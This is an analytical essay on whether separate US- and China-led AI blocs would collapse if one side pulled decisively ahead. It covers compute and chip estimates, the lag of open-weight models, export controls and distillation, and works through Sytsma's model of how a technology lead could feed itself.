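# Do Separate AI Blocs Last When One Pulls Ahead?

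## What would it mean for AI markets to split, and for the split to end?

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), are each building an AI supply chain that relies as little as possible on the other country. Both are also gathering partners. The American-led Pax Silica has 26 signatories and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 37 members, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a November 2026 editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In both countries, companies have almost no freedom left to mix American and Chinese AI technology, according to the consulting firm BCG (2026). Companies elsewhere can still mix the two, but that freedom is starting to shrink.

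People who think this division is temporary usually expect one side to pull so far ahead that staying outside its system becomes ruinously expensive and everyone else joins. Those who expect the division to last reply that technological leads fade, that countries fear depending on a dominant supplier, and that the supplier may not want them as customers.

### Blocs and the AI stack

A bloc is a group of countries that share AI suppliers, standards and trade rules and restrict a rival group's access to them. Countries that all buy the same chips but would resell them to anyone are only a market. By this definition, neither coalition is a complete bloc. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration, as The Standard points out, and Kazakhstan has joined both coalitions. Third countries are those that, like Kazakhstan, deal with both sides, or that belong firmly to neither.

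What the blocs are dividing is the AI stack, meaning the layers of technology and raw material that an AI product depends on. BCG explains it by following a question that someone types into a chatbot. From the top down, the layers are roughly these:

- Applications, the part the user sees, such as the chatbot itself or the assistant on a phone. Apple's AI features run with Alibaba as partner in China and with OpenAI everywhere else.
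- Models, which produce the answer. OpenAI's GPT series is an American example and DeepSeek a Chinese one. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.
- Data centres, the buildings full of servers where the model runs. The person asking the question meets them only as a short wait.
- Chips and the tools for making them. The graphics card in a gaming computer is a small cousin of the Nvidia processors that run AI models; Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips.
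- Minerals and energy. This layer includes the electricity that keeps the servers on, and materials such as gallium and graphite. China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data that The Standard cites.

Chips and data centres together supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models.

Not everyone divides the layers this way. BCG counts four, starting with chips. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) includes data pipelines and cybersecurity but leaves out minerals and energy, both of which Pax Silica covers, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* describes a great deal of confusion, inside and outside government, about what the term covers. The choice of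 layers matters because a country can look self-sufficient in the upper layers and be badly exposed in the lower ones. Even the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and on chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia, as one speaker said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*.

AI markets are fragmented when practical or legal obstacles keep users in one bloc from freely buying or using the other bloc's AI technology. BCG reports that most production code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform would need rewrites to run on Huawei's chips. Legal obstacles include American export controls on advanced chips and China's rule that state-funded data centres must use domestic chips. A government can lift a ban in a day, but companies would still need to rewrite their code.

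AI markets can also split only in part. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, published an argument in September 2026 that hardware can split but models cannot. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border. But nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them, and a competitor can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), which leaves almost no trace. The result would be two chip industries, with models still spreading between them. This seems right if somebody keeps releasing strong open weights, but the Chinese developers who now do so could stop.

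### Three ways a split can end

A market is integrated, rather than fragmented, when users on each side can get the technology they want, wherever it comes from. A divided market could become integrated in three ways, which would have very different results.

Followers might choose the leader's systems because they are better or cheaper. American policy aims for this outcome. The 2025 executive order seeks worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models, and it offers loans, guarantees and other federal support to companies that export complete packages. But voluntary adoption does not always favour the more advanced seller. Chinese open-source models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025, according to BCG, while American companies still led at the frontier.

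They might instead concede under pressure. The best-known version of this scenario is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supports its strategy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would grow isolated, until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would have to give up competing with the democracies, so this kind of integration resembles a peace settlement more than trade.

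The two sides might also reopen trade as rough equals, each keeping its own stack and dropping the restrictions. This doesn't require either side to lead, and a wide gap would probably make it harder, since the follower would worry about being swamped by the leader's products. The November 2026 summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen achieved less on AI than The Standard's comparison to Cold War détente suggests. The editorial itself records only symbolic pledges, and in the same month the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centres.

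According to the argument that a decisive lead will dissolve the blocs, the trailing bloc will adopt the leader's AI and make concessions. If trade reopens between equals, the split will have ended for some other reason.

### The argument for collapse, in three claims

That argument is a chain, and each link has an answer from the other side.

| Claim | The split collapses | The split lasts |
|---|---|---|
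| A | A lead can become decisive rather than fade. | Leads fade as followers catch up. |
| B | A decisive lead makes staying outside too costly for other countries. | Other countries fear dependence and will pay to avoid it. |
| C | The leader lets them in. | The leader shuts them out. |

The collapse requires all three claims to be true. If, for illustration, each has a 70% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. Someone who expects the split to survive a large lead needs only one of the claims to fail, although in practice such people tend to doubt all of them. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks down the related argument for an American race to advanced AI in much the same way. He asks separately whether a world-dominating AI is possible, whether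 the United States could build one soon enough, whether that would be good, and whether racing is the best course once rivals react. He complains that advocates usually argue for the last of these and leave the others as unstated assumptions.

Claim A depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, by trade, copying, hiring, theft or independent work. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats diffusion as the most serious objection to the idea of a runaway leader. Imitation is easier than discovery. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model by copying, and improving on, training techniques that American companies had developed. But AI may also speed up its own improvement. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of a "runaway advantage" in which each generation of AI helps to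 design and train the next, so whoever is ahead may get further ahead. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the two possibilities. It uses its title phrase to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

Claim B is about a country's outside option, the economists' term for what it would have left if it refused the leader's terms and lost access to the leader's technology. The worse the outside option, the stronger the pull. But a country that would suffer badly from being cut off could reasonably either sign up and stay on good terms with the leader, or spend money to make sure nobody can cut it off. BCG finds some middle powers already trying the second, building domestic alternatives for parts of the stack to avoid a forced choice. The European Union's backing for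 the French developer Mistral is one example. So claim B depends not only on the size of the potential loss, but also on whether the country can afford an independent system and how far it trusts the leader not to change the terms later.

On claim C, American policy has been inconsistent. The 2025 order promotes exports, but in June 2026, days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, which in practice cut off all customers (BCG). The follower's government can also block access, even when the leader allows it. As Washington allowed more high-end chips to be sold to China, Beijing kept major Chinese technology companies from deploying them, hoping that reliance on Huawei would speed up domestic chipmaking.

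There is also a tension between A and C in the chain. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. That means refusing sales, because even letting foreigners use a model over the internet gives them outputs to train their own models on. A leader that admits everyone may therefore lose the lead that drew them in. Amodei's two essays suggest a way around this, which is to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres during the critical years, then offer the bargain once the advantage is secure. It is unclear whether a leader could keep to this sequence while its own companies compete for foreign customers.

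### What kind of lead, and how decisive?

The strongest sense of "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor that could destroy a rival might still fall short of this standard, because it might not be able to rule that rival. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that the standard also depends on the world the actor lives in, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

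*The Free World Must Prevail*, published in 2024 by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI could clear this bar quickly. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give a similar advantage, because such systems could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. His argument depends on that acceleration, which nobody has observed. Iraq is also an awkward example for him, because Mateusz lists the later American war there, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, among the cases where a vastly stronger power failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

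The collapse argument does not require the leader to dominate the world. Claim B requires only that other countries be worse off refusing the leader's terms than accepting them. If the leader had a full decisive strategic advantage, B would almost certainly hold, since the leader could force any country it couldn't win over with incentives, but a country might give in long before that.

The kind of lead also matters. Sytsma's model includes the quality of the technology, how intensively each side has deployed it, and how much hardware each side has, and a side can lead in one of these without leading in the others. BCG puts the United States ahead in frontier models and infrastructure, yet it projected that China would process more than half of the world's tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the second quarter of 2026. Military power is a separate kind of lead, because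 an army has to turn a good model into working weapons before it can threaten anyone with them. Which kind of lead is needed depends on how the split ends. Voluntary adoption depends on price and quality, and open weights can meet much of that demand. Chips can't be downloaded, so a hardware lead is better suited to applying pressure.

People often state a lead in months, which can mislead because the gap in capability can widen while the lag stays the same. If capability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a doubling time of twelve months, a six-month lag means a ratio of about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same lag means a ratio of 4.

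### What "stable" means

A split is stable if it persists after a shock to relative capability, such as one side making a sudden large advance. Lasting a long time is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because two blocs that stay roughly level for fifteen years show only that they can coexist as equals. The informative cases are those in which a gap opened, because they show whether third countries changed suppliers, and whether the trailing side kept paying for its own technology or gave up and bought from the leader.

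A split could pass this test in more than one way. Amodei worries about a world of autocratic spheres, each with its own powerful AI and none able to overpower the others. In that world, the blocs last because any lead stays small or matters little. In Forethought's extreme scenario, a trading bloc that starts with more than half of world output and keeps its technology to itself grows until it produces over 99% of the total. The split survives there too, because the other countries remain outside the bloc, but they no longer matter economically.

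## How large is the lead today, and how fast does the other side catch up?

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, but its best public models are only a few months ahead. China leads in electricity and in open-weight models. These gaps don't widen or narrow together, so this section covers them separately, starting with the widest.

### Computing power and chips

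Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. That is a ratio of about seven to one. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the American advantage at about 16 to one for training alone.

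Nobody knows China's total computing power precisely. Researchers usually measure it in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published two estimates by colleagues who had not shared their numbers with each other. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad. The second article estimates the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both arrive at roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

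The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second depends on an uncertain assumption. Its author estimated a need for about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. He thinks the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would put China's total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. IFP's more recent estimate, reported by ServerNews, is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would still supply about 65% of the 2027 total. China could nearly double its stock in a year and still lose share, because the capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

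Chinese factories can't fill the gap yet. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to supply less than 4% as much computing power as the chips Nvidia ships, ServerNews reports. A single Nvidia B300 is also about seven times as fast at raw arithmetic as a chip from Huawei's Ascend 950 series, according to Epoch AI figures that the investment commentator Heffernan cites in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

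Manufacturing is much of the trouble. ASML does not ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and Huawei's main supplier, SMIC, makes its chips on an older process. One think tank, cited by Heffernan, estimates that about 26% of the chips SMIC makes at that level work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is also in short supply. In April 2026, much of Huawei's production still used processor cores that TSMC had made before Washington tightened its controls, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Huawei's output therefore exceeded what China could make on its own.

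Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power it could draw, then used Huawei's sales to estimate the mix of chips inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China can simply link more chips together because its energy is so cheap, but Horinger's size suggests that China doesn't have enough chips to do this.

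### Models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The method takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a lag quoted on release day understates how far behind open-weight models usually are.

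Open-weight models are a decent stand-in for Chinese ones, although some Chinese models are closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The scores come from an index that pools about 15 tests of hacking skill, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki (2026).

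Other groups have measured the lead in other ways. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its findings on a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a curve to the length of task that models can complete, measured in human working time. CAISI, the American government's testing body, ran its own evaluations, as did its British counterpart, AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

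| Estimate | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, on a model of June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The overall lag has changed little. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

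I would not lean on the three-month figure, though.

 

The estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train on. An average can also hide a much larger gap on particular tasks. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 hacking tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Four to seven months seems a fairer summary of the overall gap than three.

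All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, and American companies have better ones in-house. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Chinese developers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, and delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have grown across the industry, according to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The true gap is therefore wider than the public one only if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. They probably do, but outsiders have no good way to measure the difference.

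### Where China is ahead

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, who thinks energy will decide the contest. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028. But he estimates that Huawei's chip output since 2025 will fill at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. For now China has more power than its chips can use, and this advantage will matter more if the American shortage arrives before Chinese chip factories improve.

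Adoption favors Chinese models more than their quality would suggest. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of companies' tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, @IT reports. From late 2023 to March 2026, 70% of developers who made new models out of existing ones started from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the newsletter Technically.

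Closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, though that period predates much of the Chinese surge. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

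Talent is the hardest layer to measure. According to Heffernan, China publishes more AI research than the United States and receives about 74% of granted AI patents. Neither figure measures how many people can train a frontier model, which is a rarer skill than writing a paper.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, generalizes from this unevenness in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). He argues that there is no single finish line, that the two countries are following different paths, and that neither can achieve true dominance. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had already counted at least five races that a country could win or lose separately, including the races to innovate, to put AI to work in the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses.

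Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is sceptical of such scorecards. She argues that many supposed Chinese advantages matter little to frontier AI, and that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Her objection holds up well for China's electricity supply, which won't draw other countries towards China until it powers more chips. It is weaker for adoption, because a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download gives every country that might refuse American terms a better alternative, even if the model is six months old.

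### How the follower catches up

Open weights are the most visible channel for catching up, but they currently do little to help China catch up with the United States, because the best American models are closed. They mostly help everyone else, including American companies, catch up with China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The White House had hinted in July at banning such use, but within about a week 235 companies had signed an open letter against restricting open models, according to @IT.

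Distillation transfers ability from American models to Chinese ones, and it costs much less than developing that ability from scratch. Heffernan reports IFP's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of it. That share is hard to verify because better training methods at Chinese companies would also shrink the lead, and benchmark scores don't distinguish between the two causes. China rejects the American accusations of malicious distillation. Distillation works only while the follower has access to the leader's outputs, and it is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

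Published methods also help followers catch up, and sometimes a follower needs little more than proof that something works. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 arrived 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score. American companies have become more careful about what they reveal. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's report on its research, partly because publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

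Secrecy of that kind does not stop researchers from changing jobs. A researcher who leaves knows which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer months of computing time. Theft could transfer more at once, since someone who stole a copy of a model's weights would have the finished product. Job changes and thefts are both much harder to count than downloads.

The remaining channel is American chips, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle, or rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of the use of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those developers could only have rented or smuggled.

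### Controls on both sides

American export policy has loosened in one area and tightened in another. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. The exporter must show that American buyers won't go short, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, ServerNews reports.

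A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more compute than a small cluster of roughly 760 H100s. They also need one to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

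The newsletter's title puts six months of lead at stake, which would roughly double the present gap. That depends on enforcement. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing capacity in Virginia. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly: a week after it came out, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage.

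Beijing is turning away some of the chips it could have. Its order that state-funded data centres use domestic chips guarantees Huawei customers, and in May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market, according to Heffernan. The policy leaves China with less computing power now in return for a stronger supplier later. Huawei seems to be speeding up, and plans to release the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. But guaranteed sales don't fix Huawei's shortage of memory or the production problems that make most of its chips fail.

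### Can hardware split while models do not?

In a September 2026 article in Caixin Global, the economist Alicia García-Herrero expects AI to split in hardware but not in models, which she calls an "asymmetric split". She compares AI with the internet, where governments put up firewalls and restricted where data may be stored but never divided the underlying network, because a network becomes more valuable as its reach grows. In her view, whether a layer of AI splits depends on whether a single actor can control it, which is possible for chips but not for models. She considers this split the worst of both worlds, since everyone pays for two chip industries and nobody gets the security it was supposed to bring.

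Her account of chips fits the evidence well, especially now that both governments are pushing in the same direction. Models are more complicated, because anyone can copy an open-weight model but far fewer can offer it to millions of people. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using 64 or more AI chips to serve it, according to Tom's Hardware. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points lower than the best one overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower.

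BCG's projection of China's share of the world's tokens suggests that China has enough chips to run its models on a large scale. The chip shortage limits training more, and it will increasingly limit everyday use as AI agents take on longer tasks. Hardware matters even more for smaller countries. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model will probably run it on Nvidia chips, because Huawei has few to spare. Washington can restrict those chips even though it can't recall the model.

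The supply of open models is also tightening a little. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model, according to @IT. In the United States, Meta has moved from open to closed models. Weights already released will remain available, but at the present pace they will look outdated within a year. Her claim holds for current models, but whether it holds for future ones depends on a few companies' business decisions.

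### Could the gap start to widen?

The best evidence that using AI in research could speed up AI progress comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

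METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement partly on trust. METR's staff disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The study covers only one company, and nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese developer.

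If the leader doubles its speed, the effect on the lag depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose the follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its speed. If the follower keeps its old pace, a year later it will be eight months behind, and the distance between them on the index will have quadrupled. If the follower also doubles its speed four months after the leader did, the lag will stay at four months and the distance will double.

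Public data do not yet show the first pattern. In figures up to 1 September, Mozilla's analysts found the opposite, with the length of task that open models could handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. But public data might be slow to show the pattern. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

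Chinese developers also have strong models to use in their own AI research, but they lack the computing power to run as many experiments and AI assistants as their American rivals. Closed developers may also benefit from the feedback they collect from paying users, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies as a possible way for them to pull ahead. Distillation can copy a finished model's answers, but it doesn't give the follower the chips or customers that helped produce them.

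## When does a temporary lead become a lasting one?

A lead lasts if the leader can use it to get further ahead faster than rivals can copy its advances. In February 2026, Sytsma modeled this idea mathematically, with two blocs competing after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. One bloc gets a head start of three months to two years, and Sytsma calculates whether the gap closes afterward or keeps growing by itself.

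A lead becomes a decisive economic advantage if it keeps growing until no policy open to the follower could close the gap in time to matter. The term describes a capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to use it. This advantage doesn't require military supremacy or a dramatic breakthrough in AI.

### Three gaps

The model has three main gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, *x*, compares how productive each bloc's AI and other production methods are. The deployment gap, *z*, compares how much of each economy's work AI does. The hardware gap, *h*, compares the chips, data centres and power each bloc has for running AI.

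Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The yearly changes are:

- change in *x* = φ + λx·*x* + β·(the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = ξ + ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·(*z* − *h*, if positive)
- change in *h* = ψ + μ·*y* + λh·*h*

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
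|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The head start: how fast each gap grows for outside reasons, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation | 0 to 1 |
| λx | The effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 |
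| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much of an income advantage goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The first equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h* because a bloc learns only from AI it actually runs. If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware can support, the τ term in the second equation reduces deployment.

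The remaining variable, *y*, is the gap in income per person. Sytsma assumes that AI workers can replace human ones perfectly. If investors also respond quickly to higher productivity, *y* is *x* + *z*. A leader with a technology gap of 0.2 and a deployment gap of 0.3 would have an income gap of 0.5 and be about 65% richer per person. If capital builds up slowly, *y* starts at 70% of that sum and rises to the full amount later. When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z*.

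### When a lead feeds itself

To see what happens after the head start, set φ, ξ and ψ to zero. Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. Two equations then decide the outcome:

- change in *x* = λx·*x* + β·*z*
- change in *z* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even without help from deployment. This is the self-improvement route, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

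A lead can also grow when λx is negative, so that copying steadily erodes it. The technology gap widens if learning from deployment outweighs the copying, which requires *z*/*x* to be more than |λx|/β. The deployment gap widens if better technology outweighs imitation, which requires *z*/*x* to be less than ρ/|λz|. Both can widen together only if there is room between these two limits, and rearranging them gives the test:

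β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the leaks.

Now suppose that hardware is scarce. The leader can deploy only as much AI as it has hardware for, so *h* replaces *z* in the technology equation. Income is *x* + *h*, which changes the hardware equation to μ·*x* + (λh + μ)·*h*. The pair has the same form as before, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. With λx still negative, the lead grows if:

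β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

In this loop, a richer bloc buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower can't afford to keep up. The test assumes that capital adjusts quickly. If it adjusts slowly, the algebra is longer but the loop is the same.

Neither test includes the size of the starting lead. In this model, a lead of any size will eventually become enormous if the feedback is strong enough, and will fade if it isn't.

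### Four worked cases

Sytsma gives four sets of parameters, each representing a different view of how AI might develop. In all four, the leader has a six-month head start, which puts it roughly 28% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: fades |
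| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: grows | 0.015 against 0.005: grows |

The "stable gap" stays roughly steady only because hardware is scarce. With scarce hardware, the equations give a gap that shrinks by about 2% a year and would take more than 30 years to halve. With plentiful hardware, the gap grows by about 13% a year and doubles in about five years. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. A leader could make its lead grow by ending its shortage of chips or electricity, without any breakthrough in AI.

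In the "development flywheel" case, any one gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else added to it. The lead still grows by about 70% a year when hardware is plentiful and 15% when it is scarce. But Sytsma sets both β and ρ at 0.9, near the top of their ranges, and nobody has measured either.

Oddly, the lead in the "intelligence explosion" grows faster when hardware is scarce (20% a year) than when it is not (14%). This is because Sytsma sets μ at 0.15, above the highest value in his simulations, so the hardware lead sustains its own growth.

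### Four thousand runs

Because many of the parameters are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from their ranges. He ran the model 4,000 times, using four lengths of head start and both fast and slow capital. About 20% of the runs converged, meaning the gap tended back towards parity. This share hardly changed with the length of the head start, as expected, since the tests for convergence ignore the starting lead.

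In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, the leader became at least a hundred times richer per person than the follower within 20 years. That requires the leader's income per person to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years. Of these 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96%) involved self-improving technology. Another 80 reached the hundredfold gap by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, because deployment soon outgrows the available hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it, and the fastest runs took three years.

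The remaining 28% of runs diverged too slowly to reach the hundredfold mark. Their leaders were on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these leads as decisive because they would keep widening forever in his equations, but a follower that still has three-quarters of the leader's income has plenty of ways to respond. The hundredfold runs fit his verbal definition much better.

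The shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how λx was sampled. Sytsma gives every value from −0.30 to 0.50 the same chance, so about five-eighths of the runs assume self-improvement from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the others. If self-improvement has a one-in-four chance of outrunning diffusion, the overall figure falls from 51% to about 24%. At one in ten, it falls to about 13%.

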